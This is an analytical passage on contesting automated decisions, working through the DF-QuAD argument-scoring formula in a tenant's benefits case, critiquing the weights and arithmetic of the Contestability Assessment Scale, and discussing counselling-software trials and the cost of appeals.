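Many disputes have no decisive rule, only evidence of varying strength on both sides. In Freedman and colleagues' work on "argumentative" language models for checking claims, the model writes arguments for and against a claim and scores each one. A fixed formula then combines the scores into a verdict.

One such formula is called DF-QuAD. All its scores lie between 0 and 1. Let b be the claim's base score before anyone considers the arguments, s the strength of the arguments that support it, and a the strength of those that attack it. The final score is

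b + (1 − b)(s − a) if s is at least as large as a, and

b − b(a − s) if a is larger.

In the tenant's case, the claim that her son lives with her has a base score of 0.5, and the city stops her benefit if the final score is above 0.5. His driving licence shows her address, which supports the claim with a strength of 0.8. His rental contract in another town attacks it with a strength of 0.6. The support is stronger by 0.2, so the claim scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 and her benefit stops.

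She then shows that her son got the licence before he moved out, and the reviewer cuts its strength to 0.3. The claim now scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35, and she keeps her benefit.

The tenant can see which piece of evidence counted most against her. She can also work out that she wins if the number for the licence falls below 0.6, so she knows how far a challenge must lower it. If the city accepts her evidence, it can keep its decision only by altering another number, which an auditor could see. A chatbot that changes its answer after half of all objections offers none of these checks.

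The outcome still depends on who sets the scores. If the city had started from a base score of 0.8, the same successful challenge would have left the claim at 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.56, and her benefit would have stopped anyway. With any base score above about 0.71, her objection could not save her benefit, even though nobody has disputed it. The city should therefore have to justify the base score, perhaps by showing how often such claims turn out to be true.

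The formula also treats separate arguments as independent evidence. It multiplies the supporting arguments' shortfalls from 1 and subtracts the result from 1, so two arguments at 0.5 have a joint strength of 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Suppose the city also finds the son's old address on his car registration and insurance, and gives each 0.3, like the licence. The three documents together reach 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. That lifts the claim to 0.53, enough to stop the benefit again, even if the address on all three came from the same old form. A language model could have the same effect by wording one weak argument in three different ways.

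If the formula produces the decision, the arguments and their scores determine the result, which is an advantage over an explanation written afterwards. But the formula doesn't show why the language model gave the licence a score of 0.8, and the model might rate the same document differently for tenants with foreign names. If another model made the decision and a language model only supplied arguments for it later, those arguments may be unrelated to how the first model reached its result.

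### The Contestability Assessment Scale

A deployer can score how contestable its system is overall with the Contestability Assessment Scale, a questionnaire in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* that covers eight properties. The deployer divides each property's points by the maximum, multiplies the result by a weight, and adds up the eight results to get a score from 0 to 1. The table shows the paper's example of a bank that uses an opaque credit model.

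| Property | Weight | Bank's points | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 | 1 of 2 | 0.150 |
| Openness to contestation | 0.12 | 1 of 2 | 0.060 |
| Traceability (logs) | 0.12 | 7 of 10 | 0.084 |
| Built-in safeguards | 0.12 | 1 of 1 | 0.120 |
| Adaptivity | 0.10 | 0 of 2 | 0.000 |
| Auditing | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
| Ease of contestation | 0.07 | 3 of 10 | 0.021 |
| Quality of explanations | 0.07 | 20 of 50 | 0.028 |

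The contributions add up to 0.513, although the paper prints 0.44. Its totals for the bank after improvements are also wrong, printed as 0.62 and 0.85 when the contributions add up to 0.80 and 0.96.

The weights are a more serious problem, because whether people can contest a decision at all, and how easily, counts for only 0.19 of the total. A fully explained, logged and audited system that nobody could appeal against might score 0.81. If it also got nothing for adaptivity, because it never corrected a decision, it would score 0.71. Both figures are well above the bank's score, even though the bank's applicants can appeal online for free.

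The paper gives explainability the largest weight on the grounds that the other properties depend on it. Some challenges do require an explanation of the model, but people can often contest bad data without one. Robodebt recipients, for example, needed payslips and a tribunal willing to look at them. Under the paper's weights, expensive changes to the model also count for more than cheap improvements for applicants. Replacing the bank's model with one that is explainable by design would add 0.15, while offering appeals in a second language would add 0.007.

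Some of the criteria are vague. The paper defines built-in safeguards in one place as protections for people who complain and in another as mechanisms that prevent harmful decisions. The bank gets full marks for safeguards that the paper calls minimal, because the only options are "none" and "present". It gets one point out of two for openness, although the questionnaire awards two when end users can contest decisions. Correcting that mark alone would raise the bank's score to 0.573.

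The paper acknowledges that the assessments are subjective and lets users choose other weights, as long as they keep the same order of priority. A better rule would give a system zero if the people it affects cannot contest its decisions, however well it does otherwise. The scale should also count the results of challenges. The paper's mathematical definition of contestability includes how often each group's challenges succeed, but the questionnaire omits this. A success rate alone wouldn't be enough, though, because a lenient reviewer can reverse many correct decisions.

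Despite these faults, the ten questions about ease of contestation make a good checklist for a benefits office. They cover deadlines, progress updates, free access, help for people with disabilities and protection from retaliation, among other things. The office could publish its answers without adding them up.

### Trials and costs

Few of these designs have been tested with the people they are supposed to help. CORE-MI is a partial exception. In *It's hard to argue with a computer*, Hirsch, Soma and Merced (2018) had 10 novice and 11 experienced counsellors conduct mock sessions and look at the software's summaries, then interviewed them about the summaries. The novices seemed willing to accept their scores because they thought the software was objective. The experienced counsellors seemed more likely to question scores that didn't match their own impressions.

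Letting people examine the basis for a score may help them least when they are least sure of themselves. However, the study didn't establish which scores were wrong, so some experienced counsellors may have rejected accurate criticism. All 21 participants could imagine using the tool for feedback and supervision, but four worried that employers might misuse it. The sessions were mock ones, so nobody's job depended on the result.

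People can also like a system without being able to challenge it. The review *Technology-Based Methods for Training Counseling Skills in Behavioral Health* describes a test of CORE-MI with 21 providers, in which more than 80% of users found the tool easy to use and intended to adopt it. These figures don't show whether anyone got a wrong score corrected, though a developer could present them as evidence of a successful contestable design.

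The larger experiments on appeals have a similar gap, since they measured how people felt about the process, not whether it corrected more mistakes. To measure corrections, a city could randomly send tenants either its old refusal letter or a new one with their data, the reasons for the refusal and a simple way to reply. Independent reviewers would examine a random sample of cases from each group, including those that nobody appealed. The new letter would be better if it led the city to correct more wrong refusals without overturning many more right ones.

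There is little information on what any of this costs. Ploug and Holm mention the expense of collecting information and training staff to explain it, but give no figures. The paper on the assessment scale rates its recommendations as highly or moderately feasible, but doesn't give costs either.

A rough calculation shows why a deployer might hesitate. Suppose the city refuses 10,000 applications a year, 4% of the applicants appeal, and each appeal takes a reviewer 90 minutes. The appeals take 600 hours a year, and if the new letter doubles their number, the city needs another 600. If 100 of the extra appeals succeed and each is worth €3,000 to the tenant, the city pays out €300,000 more in benefits. In its budget this may look like a cost of the new letter, even if the city already owed the tenants the money.
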